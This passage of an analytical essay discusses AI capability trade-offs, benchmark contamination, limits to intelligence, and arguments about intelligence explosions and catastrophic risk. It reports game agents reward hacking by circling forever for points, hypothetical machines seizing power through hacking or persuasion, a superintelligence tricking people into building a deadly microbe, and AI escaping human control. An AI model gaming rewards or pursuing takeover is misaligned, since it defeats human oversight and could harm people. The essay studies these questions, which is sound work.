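| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

In a study by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training made a model much more likely to give harmful answers, and subsequent safety training made it worse at reasoning. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

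Huang and colleagues' results for other models are less consistent with a fixed trade-off between capability and safety. LIMO32B lost 8 points on a science benchmark after training on SafeChain, while its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, and they suspect this was because SafeChain's answers came from a related DeepSeek model and so were familiar to it. That fits the finding that models forget less when training stays close to their own behaviour. But the DeepSeek model's share of harmful answers also fell only a little, from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent.

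The safety tax isn't logically necessary. A request for help with a crime looks different from an equation, so a model can refuse one and solve the other. The loss looks more like ordinary forgetting, and researchers have tried remedies similar to those used for forgetting. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, including freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples can reduce the tax. But length alone can't explain Huang and colleagues' results, because DirectRefusal had the shortest reasoning and harmed the model's reasoning ability the most.

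According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), such remedies reduced the loss, but a slight loss remained. *SAVeR²* (2026) aims to remove it with reinforcement learning on moderately difficult safety problems. Huang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on models with 32 billion parameters, so their experiments can't show whether the loss would shrink in larger models or with reinforcement learning.

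Released AI models can combine strong reasoning with safety. OpenAI tested its reasoning model o3 and its predecessor, o1, with prompts designed to get around their safety training. On prompts written by people, o3 avoided unsafe answers 100 per cent of the time and o1 97 per cent. On another set, both scored 97 per cent. These figures don't show how well o3 would have reasoned without safety training, so the training may still have weakened its reasoning somewhat.

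### Reasoning and factual reliability

o3 did worse than o1 on one measure of honesty about facts. PersonQA, an internal OpenAI benchmark, asks questions about people and records how often a model answers correctly and how often it hallucinates, which means making up false information. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the figures on his blog (Willison (2025)):

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
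|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that both rates are shares of all the questions. If so, o3 left far fewer questions unanswered than o1, so it got more right and more wrong. Answering more often explains only part of o3's higher hallucination rate, because 36 per cent of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 25 per cent of o1's.

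Which model is better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a hallucination loses half a point, o3 averages 0.43 points per question and o1 averages 0.39. If a hallucination loses a full point, o1 leads with 0.31 to o3's 0.26. Some of this trade-off would occur in any system whose answers are uncertain, because lowering the confidence threshold for answering produces more right answers and more wrong ones. More accurate knowledge, or better estimates of which answers are likely to be wrong, would improve both rates at once.

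The table is weak evidence that reasoning training causes hallucination, because o1 and o3 are finished products that differ in more than one way. Willison also doubted that the result deserved its headlines. Harmon and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing the same models before and after reasoning training. They found that larger models forgot less, and that forgetting was small overall but moderate on general knowledge questions and large on questions about culture.

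That supports a link between reasoning training and some loss of factual knowledge, but neither comparison tests whether replay or gentler settings would prevent the loss. The drop in reliability can't count as a frontier without an experiment that varies one model's reasoning training while holding its willingness to answer constant.

### Accuracy against time and money

The trade-off between accuracy and computation is more dependable. In 2024, OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest with six problems worth 600 points in total. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the system wrote thousands of candidate programs for each problem, chose 50 to submit, and scored 213 points. Choosing 50 at random would have earned about 156, while submitting up to 10,000 per problem would have earned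 362, enough for a gold medal. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) later reported reaching gold-medal level with a freely available model by generating many candidate programs and selecting carefully among them.

Better training can let a model reach the same accuracy with fewer attempts. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained a small model from the chip company NVIDIA on 22,000 programming problems. Before this training, it scored 130 points on the 2025 Olympiad with one attempt at each problem, and 272 when they combined its best results from 200 attempts. Afterwards, it scored 291 with one attempt. The cost may not fall 200-fold, because attempts can differ in length.

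The improved model still benefited from more attempts, reaching 461 points with 200 attempts, so training had shifted the trade-off without removing it. The best use of a budget also depended on its size, as in the earlier invented example where two systems' scores crossed. The small model led a much larger one by 361 to 344 after one round of submissions, but the larger one led by 502 to 468 after five rounds, in which the models learned from the scores of their earlier programs.

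This trade-off will probably remain however much methods improve. A system with more time can always stop early, so extra time never lowers the best result it could achieve, and on hard problems often raises it. But the trade-off is between accuracy and resources, not between two abilities.

### Gains that spread

Training can also improve abilities it didn't target, but an average score may hide these gains if losses offset them. If fine-tuning turns ten wrong answers into right ones and ten right answers into wrong ones, the score stays the same. Harmon and colleagues therefore tracked individual questions through almost 30 combinations of model and training, and corrected for lucky guesses.

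One study found that instruction tuning and reasoning training produced moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, with low to moderate forgetting overall. Some of these gains probably came from the models making better use of what they already knew. Training a general model on a large amount of code or mathematics helped less, because gains in the specialised subject rarely spread to others. One coding model answered a question about American presidents and then went on writing code. Training in one skill can therefore improve others, but this depends on what the training teaches. Following instructions and reasoning step by step are useful in more subjects than knowing a programming language.

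General training can also improve a model's performance on a task more than training specialised for that task. OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving o1 extra programming training and a selection strategy that engineers had designed for contests. It then tested o3, which had more reinforcement learning but no human-designed contest strategy. The ratings in this table are from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and use a scale similar to chess ratings.

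| System | Codeforces rating | Points at the 2024 Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | not given |
| o1-ioi | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

o3 needed only about 1,000 candidate programs per problem. During training, it had learned to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the results with those of its faster one. It also did much better than o1 at fixing faults in real software, so its progress was not confined to contests.

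Kelly's rule that specialists beat generalists fails here, but the comparison was unequal because o3 had more training than o1-ioi, and the version of o3 tested on the Olympiad problems had more recent data. In the allocation model from the previous section, a generalist with a large enough budget also beats a specialist with a small one. Specialising still helped when both models started from o1. Extra training in programming alone raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807, and the contest strategy accounted for the rest of o1-ioi's gain.

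The results from Ficek and colleagues show the same pattern in newer systems. With one attempt at the 2025 Olympiad, their small specialist model scored 48.5 per cent of the points, ahead of the 45.5 per cent scored by a general NVIDIA model with 18 times as many parameters. But GLM-5.2, a stronger general model from another developer, scored 66 per cent. A larger specialist that they prepared for the 2026 Olympiad then scored 535 points in an unofficial run that the organisers did not supervise. The best human contestant scored 498.

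Specialising is therefore still worthwhile at the highest level of performance, even though the next general model may overtake the specialist. Its effect on other abilities is unclear, because Ficek and colleagues' main results cover only programming contests and OpenAI's comparison on real software leaves out o1-ioi. Measuring any loss would require training a specialist and a generalist from the same starting model, with the same amount of training, and testing both on a wide range of other work.

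## Is there a maximum to intelligence?

Trade-offs concern how a developer divides limited resources, whereas an ability at its ceiling can't improve no matter how many resources go into it.

People who talk about maximising intelligence may mean that it has no upper limit, or has one that a machine could reach. They may also mean that a developer can raise it by choosing a measure and increasing that. Either claim can be true without the other. Skill at chess has an upper limit, which is perfect play, yet developers have improved chess programs for decades by selecting whatever wins more games. An ability with no upper limit might have no measure that rises only when the ability does.

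### Perfect play

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a world that contains only tic-tac-toe games. The definition of intelligence would be uncontroversial in such a world. Several strategies never lose, and programs can learn them by playing against themselves. No strategy does better, so faster computers would play more games per second without improving their play.

Chess has an optimal strategy too. To find it, a player would trace every possible continuation to the end of the game, then work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. The number of continuations makes this hard. If a player has 30 legal moves in every position, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work, so a computer that is 1,000 times faster can look only about two moves further. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build an optimal chess player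 but probably not an optimal Go player, and he notes that anyone can design a game too complex for every computer that could ever exist. Skill at such a game would have a maximum that nobody will reach.

AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, sets the upper limit on universal intelligence. Hutter grants that, taken at face value, this limit makes an intelligence explosion impossible, because real machines could only approach AIXI's score gradually. But humans may score so low that this progress would look like an explosion to them. A tiny lead near the limit might also decide which agent survives or gains power.

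Hutter argues that if AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, a society of competing machines with ever more computing power should come to consist of approximations to AIXI, because competition would favour machines that are better at achieving their goals. Mathematicians could study such a society in advance, for example by asking whether AIXI would copy itself. Hutter thinks it probably would if it expected the copies to be useful. His later work with Leike makes this outcome less definite, because each reference machine has its own AIXI and some of those agents follow a useless policy forever.

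The finite ceiling is also partly a choice. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in every environment at 1, but anyone can rescale a bounded score into an unbounded one. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose intelligence I rises steadily and reaches 1, perfect play, at time 1. If researchers report 1/(1 − I) instead, its intelligence goes to infinity at time 1. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which an extra 0.001 is always a tiny improvement, but this assumes that equal steps on that scale are equal gains in intelligence. Chess has a best possible strategy, which both scales put at the top, but the choice of scale determines whether its score is 1 or infinity.

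### Chance, physics and nearer limits

Chance limits how well any agent can do at some tasks. In Legg and Hutter's game with two fair coins, even the best strategy wins only half the time. Chaotic systems such as the weather also limit performance, though less strictly. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend useful forecasts by only about ten days.

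Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game it started at a disadvantage. A perfect chess player who began without a queen would probably lose to a strong human. Ord also thinks some predictions of other agents' behaviour may be intractable.

Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can support. Hutter considers infinite computation in a finite time unlikely for this reason, but today's computers are still extremely far from the physical limits. Past a certain point, a civilisation would need more matter to keep adding computing power. Ord notes that the Sun is one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow and cubic. A sphere that expands at a fixed speed has eight times the volume after twice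 the time, and cubic growth eventually falls behind any exponential growth.

Progress could stop much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data also lack much of what people know, especially what they don't put into words. Ord therefore criticises the habit of assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in omniscience or perfect rationality.

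Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, also expects improvement to flatten out. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, and says a ball is soon so round that further improvement is marginal. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a scalar but calls the post mostly wrong. A limit is plausible under Chollet's definition, because any learner needs a certain amount of information to learn a task. But we can't tell from this comparison how close people already are to that limit, and they could be far from it.

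### When only the measure goes to infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Ord borrows a distinction from physics between singularities that come from how something is measured and those that belong to the thing itself. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained a singularity at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, meaning that it came from his choice of coordinates and disappears in others. The singularity at the centre remains whatever coordinates they use, so they call it essential.

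Ord's example for AI is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system does tasks that take an hour each and gets a share p of them right. On average it fails once every 1/(1 − p) hours, which is the formula Hutter applied to chess. In this invented case, reliability rises by two percentage points a year:

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Mean time between failures |
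|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 hours |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 25 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 50 hours |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

The number of tasks the system gets right rises steadily until it stops making mistakes, while the time between failures grows faster and faster and then becomes infinite. By year 5 the system has mastered only one kind of task, and it might still be slow, expensive and useless at anything harder. Someone who saw only the last column might mistake this for an intelligence explosion.

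Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's suite, however long they were. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. It might also use much more computing power than another system doing the same work.

Taking the logarithm of a quantity can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't create or remove a singularity, because if a quantity passes every finite level by a certain date, so does its logarithm. People who disagree about which of these two scales is right for AI can therefore agree about whether progress is heading for a singularity. This no longer holds if one scale fits the infinite range of the other into a finite interval, as when reliability is measured as a percentage instead of in hours between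 failures.

Ord also gives a reason to doubt infinite growth on any scale. Suppose each AI system builds a successor and raises its level by the square of the current level, starting from 1. If growth were continuous, the level would reach infinity after one unit of time. If each successor takes one unit of time to build, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which grow very quickly but always remain finite. Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, the level can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per step, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks this is highly unlikely, because training a model takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Bostrom's illustration in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months depends on continuous growth. Even with a minimum generation time, the same feedback could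 produce growth faster than any exponential for a while.

### Do improvements get harder to find?

Growth in intelligence may also slow long before it reaches any ceiling. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent quantity, but he disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

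Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was below one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, only because companies spent vastly more on semiconductor research, whose productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas are hard to find no matter who is looking for them.

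He adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a job and can't speed up the rest, the whole job gets at most ten times faster, however fast the machine is. Speeding up the nine-tenths by a factor of 100 makes the whole job 9.2 times faster, which is already close to that limit.

These points weaken one of Bostrom's arguments. Bostrom gets growth that reaches infinity from his equation by supposing that improvement gets easier as intelligence rises. He appeals to Moore's law, arguing that if capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, improvement must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, and that doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't make a computer twice as intelligent. If it did, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

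Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in tasks such as weather prediction. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a linear gain in chess or Go rating is also an exponential gain in the odds of winning, which are an equally accurate measure. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a metric that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon does, although each extra hour may not represent the same gain in ability.

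Diminishing returns also don't rule out explosive growth by themselves. Ord sets out the standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In the version for AI, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is positive and represents Thorstad's problem, that ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But once AI systems do the research, better software lets the same computers run more researchers. If C is the amount of computing power, L equals C × A, and the equation becomes:

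dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Growth is now faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, the exponent on A is 1.3 and efficiency goes to infinity in finite time. If β is 1 instead, the exponent is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so the dispute is about how much harder they get.

Nobody has measured this well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates the returns to research on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and the ranges fall on both sides of the threshold, but it warns that the data on research inputs and outputs are poor. On bottlenecks, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) replies that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the slow steps could keep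 getting faster. That may postpone Thorstad's bottleneck for a long time, but Ord expects the time for a training run to reach a minimum eventually.

Thorstad is therefore right that the case for sustained explosive growth is unproven, but the same measurements don't justify confidence that growth will die out. The model also leaves out intelligence. Ord stresses that A measures how efficiently software does work at a given level, so an explosion in A would supply a huge number of researchers without necessarily making any of them cleverer.

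### Raising the score

Developers can optimise only what they measure, and a score can rise for reasons unrelated to ability. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard test of coding skill. Each problem comes from a real fault in open-source software. A model reads a description of the fault and the surrounding code, then writes a fix that must pass tests the model can't see.

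OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. At least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and serious flaws were found in 59.4 per cent of these problems. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, while others checked for additional features that the description didn't include.

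That share applies only to the hardest problems, since OpenAI didn't audit the rest. It still comes to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If none of those could be solved honestly, a flawless programmer would score about 84 per cent, only three points above the best model.

A model could score higher by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the real software had added such a setting at about that time. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description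 for some problems. Gemini could recite the fix, including line numbers, when given only a problem's identification number.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because the problems come from public code that many developers use for training. Models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, so a rising score reflected both programming skill and exposure to the problems. OpenAI concluded that exposure accounted for more and more of the improvement. A developer who used this score to choose between two training methods could easily have picked the one that led to more memorisation.

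OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of memorised answers. The best score on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that test too.

A sound test can also fail once AI systems can answer nearly all its questions. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

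The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Its update addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent, so the errors can't explain a score of 5 per cent. Better mathematics is the obvious explanation for most of the rise.

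Tier 4 can no longer measure how much better the next model is, so a flat line at the top of its graph wouldn't mean that mathematical ability had reached a limit. Developers also have no Tier 4 score left to optimise. Optimising a measure can raise an ability only while better models still score higher, so someone has to keep writing harder questions. That gets difficult once no person can reliably solve them, although in games and formal proofs a computer can check the result.

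### Room above the human level

A machine can be far above human level even if intelligence has a maximum, as long as people are far enough below it. Chess skill has a maximum, which is perfect play, but the best programs are still so much better than people that they would never lose to one. In tic-tac-toe, an attentive person already plays perfectly, so a machine can't play better, though it can play faster.

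The room for machines to surpass people differs from task to task. Graduates already get nearly everything right on the first version of ARC-AGI, so a machine can hardly be more accurate. On the hardest Tier 4 problems, there was clearly a lot of room. If Ord is right about chaotic systems and predictions of other agents, there may be much less room in forecasting politics or markets, where better reasoning can't replace missing information. No machine can far surpass people at tic-tac-toe, so Good's definition is impossible to satisfy if taken literally. Bostrom's definition allows such exceptions.

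Hutter doubts that people are already close to the best achievable at reaching their goals, but he can't rule it out. Some behaviour that once looked irrational made sense after researchers identified the right goal. But dogs are more intelligent than worms and people more intelligent than dogs, and he knows of no good argument that the series should stop just above us. Yudkowsky and Soares also say on If Anyone Builds It that there are levels AI hasn't reached. The argument from animals is suggestive at best, because three cases are a weak basis for predicting the next. Chess is better evidence, since people had studied it for centuries before machines showed how much better it could be played.

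Rapid progress doesn't require an infinite scale either. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else. The advances and the ceiling would be the same as with human researchers alone, but ten years of progress would take one year.

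## Do the arguments for catastrophic risk need a single scale?

In the usual argument for an AI catastrophe, machines become far more capable than people, at least one of them has a goal that conflicts with human survival, and people can't stop it. Writers often describe every step in terms of "intelligence", but only some versions of the argument require intelligence to be a quantity.

### An explosion without intelligence

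In its reply to Davis, MIRI relied on Chalmers's attempt to do without a measure of intelligence. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) begins with the ordinary version of the intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine as intelligent as the average human, and soon afterwards one more intelligent than any human. That machine leads to superintelligence, which might mean an intellect at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers adds that a disaster or a decision to stop could interrupt the process at any point.

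The last stage of Chalmers's argument is the explosion, in which each machine designs a successor better than itself by at least some fixed amount, so a long enough series reaches superintelligence. Chalmers admits that this depends on how one measures intelligence. If the argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. This restriction does little to answer critics who think those intuitions don't settle how much each ability should count.

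His second version replaces intelligence with two capacities. The first, G, is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. His example is programming ability. The second, H, is anything people care about, such as the ability to do science or wage war, provided that enough G always brings any given level of H. If people can create a machine with more G than they have, and nothing interferes, G will explode and H will rise with it.

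*The singularity overview and framework* (2012) concludes from this that the dispute over general intelligence is a "red herring". Thorstad, who rejects an intelligence explosion for other reasons, also grants that its defenders may not need general intelligence. But Chalmers's word "proportionately" is a claim about amounts, so he has replaced one quantity with another.

### What proportionality requires

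Let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can give to a machine it creates. Chalmers requires that whenever system a has more G than system b:

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

If people can build a machine with δ times their own G, that machine can build one with at least δ² times the human level, and the nth generation has at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1, 49 generations are enough to pass 100 times the human level.

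The condition compares ratios, so it needs a scale with a true zero. In the invented series below, every machine has twice its builder's G. The relabelled column replaces G with 1 + log₂ G, which keeps the machines in the same order.

| Generation | G | Ratio to builder | Relabelled G | Ratio to builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| First machine | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second machine | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
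| Third machine | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Fourth machine | 16 | 2 | 5 | 1.25 |

Proportionality requires that the ratio of a machine's score to its builder's never falls as G rises. The same machines therefore meet this requirement on the original scale but not on the relabelled one. The conclusion that G rises without limit also depends on the scale, since G/(1 + G) always stays below 1.

All three scales agree on which machine is the first to do a given task, such as breaking into a bank's computers without help. Someone who worries about an intelligence explosion can therefore predict that the series of machines will pass a specified level of ability within some number of years. To make that prediction, they need an ordering of the machines, a threshold and a date, but not a unit of ability.

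The argument also needs a reason to think that the series will get that far. Being able to rank the machines by intelligence doesn't provide one. Chalmers describes diminishing returns in which the first machine is 10 per cent better than its builder, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on. Each machine is better than the one before, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Proportionality would rule such cases out, which is why Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption.

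His evidence for it is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability seems to have let the computing pioneer Alan Turing design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, and notes that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. Both objections are sound. Better evidence would come from recording how long each generation of AI systems that do AI research takes to reach levels of ability named in advance.

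Even knowing the correct growth rate wouldn't settle whether there will be an explosion. Whether exponential growth counts as accelerating depends on whether one measures the amount added each year, which rises, or the percentage increase, which stays constant. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes about 20.

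### Does design ability bring other abilities?

An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if no other ability kept up. Chalmers says it is an open question how far cognitive capacities correlate, and that correlations found in people may not hold in machines. The benchmark studies described earlier support a rough common ranking of language models, but they don't show that improving one ability improves the others.

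Chalmers weakens this requirement. A machine that is good at designing systems doesn't need H itself, as long as it can create a system that has H. For example, a program that is bad at persuasion might be able to train a persuasive one. This would work even in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers have to work on each ability separately, because the machine would be the developer. It would still need data, computers and time for each new ability.

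Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is motivation, because people may decide not to build machines capable of starting one, or the machines may decide not to build successors. Neither possibility depends on how intelligence is measured.

### Intelligence and goals

The next step of the argument is that a highly capable machine could have a harmful goal. Bostrom supports this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other.

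Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that either intelligence or goals can fit on a single axis, but their main objection is that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and they accept the orthogonality thesis. They argue, however, that the first claim is true of general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it, while the second is true of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. If so, the two claims do not together imply that AI threatens human existence.

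Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't fix the argument. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to do the same, and might then give up a goal that required killing everyone. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be harmless because its reasoning is too narrow. A chess program, for example, has no information about anything beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that more computers would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason beyond the game in this way would never question whether winning matters.

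Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could question its goal and still keep it. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would judge any other goal by how many paperclips would result from adopting it. Switching to the preservation of ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the AI would refuse. Häggström allows for strange exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first one changed its goal, and offer to maintain 10¹⁷ of them if it did.

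On this account, instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims, because a machine would use its understanding of people, including their ethics, to pursue the goal it has. Häggström doesn't need a single scale for this either. He calls intelligence multidimensional and says that increasing it means improving on at least one dimension without getting worse on any other (dominance).

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics and have no wish to act on them. Dung also argues from reinforcement learning, where developers can reward a system for almost anything and it will get better at that. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles forever because it earned points. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward they liked to train all the abilities a superintelligence needs.

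Häggström recognises that his reply could fail because there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to obey. He doubts this, but admits that his defence is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Dung addresses the idea that sincere moral judgements always motivate. About 41 per cent of the specialists in a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards some version of this idea. But those philosophers don't usually deny that a person can talk expertly about morality without being motivated by it. They say that such a person isn't making real moral judgements, which wouldn't make a similar machine any less dangerous.

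These replies show that a highly capable system can probably have a harmful goal, but not how often this will happen. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to understand the world may depend on each other. If he is right, most superintelligent machines might be moral, even though an immoral one is possible. That would greatly lower the risk, but only evidence about real systems can settle whether he is right.

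A perfect scale of intelligence would not affect this dispute, because Müller and Cannon ask whether having one kind of ability leads to having another. The argument for catastrophe also requires only that at least one harmful goal can be combined with enough ability to do the harm, which is a weaker claim than the full orthogonality thesis.

### Which abilities are enough?

A machine that dominated people would presumably have enough ability to defeat them. Dung notes that superiority in some strategically important areas might be enough, without superintelligence. To see what this requires, imagine that there are only two ways to seize power. One needs level 4 in hacking and level 2 in persuasion, and the other needs level 3 in persuasion and level 4 in biology. Here are two machines:

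| Machine | Hacking | Persuasion | Biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

X can carry out the plan based on hacking, while Y can't carry out either plan, even though Y has a higher total and is better at two of the three abilities. Ranking the machines by total would therefore focus attention on the wrong one. Any machine that dominates X can also carry out X's plan, and showing this requires only an order within each ability.

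Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) uses similar reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion. Bostrom defines superintelligence as covering virtually all domains of interest, but Benthall points out that an explosion depends only on the domains that help a machine improve its own intelligence. A machine that writes bad poetry could therefore still undergo an explosion, but a single essential ability that resists improvement would be enough to prevent one.

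Benthall focuses on prediction, which a machine needs for almost any goal and which hacking and manipulation partly depend on. He considers four ways a machine could get better at it. It could calculate more accurately, but not beyond perfect accuracy. It could calculate faster, but not beyond the limits of its hardware. It could start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way of choosing them without data. Or it could get better data, which requires interacting with the outside world. He concludes that a machine can't improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, and that people should worry more about who controls data and computers.

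This is a good argument that a machine couldn't become all-powerful while cut off from the outside world. It is much weaker for a machine with an internet connection and money, which could collect data and rent computers. Benthall treats the difficulty of getting data as unknown and says his case isn't decisive. The limits he identifies may also be far above human level.

His other argument has the same flaw as the one he criticises. He notes that Bostrom's growth equation has no units, then shows that if improvement gets harder in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly and never explodes. But without a unit, relabelling the scale can turn his straight line into an exponential curve, so neither his line nor Bostrom's curve is a fact about the machines.

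### Narrow systems with human partners

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, goes further and argues that machines far better than people in only one or two domains are a more urgent danger than superintelligence. He calls them savants, and his examples range from a pocket calculator to a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A mind can do harm only through the systems it controls, such as weapons, laboratories or other people. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and Sotos remarks that Stalin's brain couldn't have killed a million people in two years if it had been in Switzerland.

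Bostrom describes a superintelligence that designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malicious people could make such a microbe sooner, using savant software for the biological expertise and their own laboratories and skills for the rest. Together, the people and the software are at least as good as an unaided human in every domain and far better in one or two, so the pair dominates the human even though the software alone doesn't.

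Sotos also tries to calculate how much a superintelligence would add to the danger. If N people or machines could each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the median time that civilisation lasts is:

years = ln 0.5 / (N ln(1 − P))

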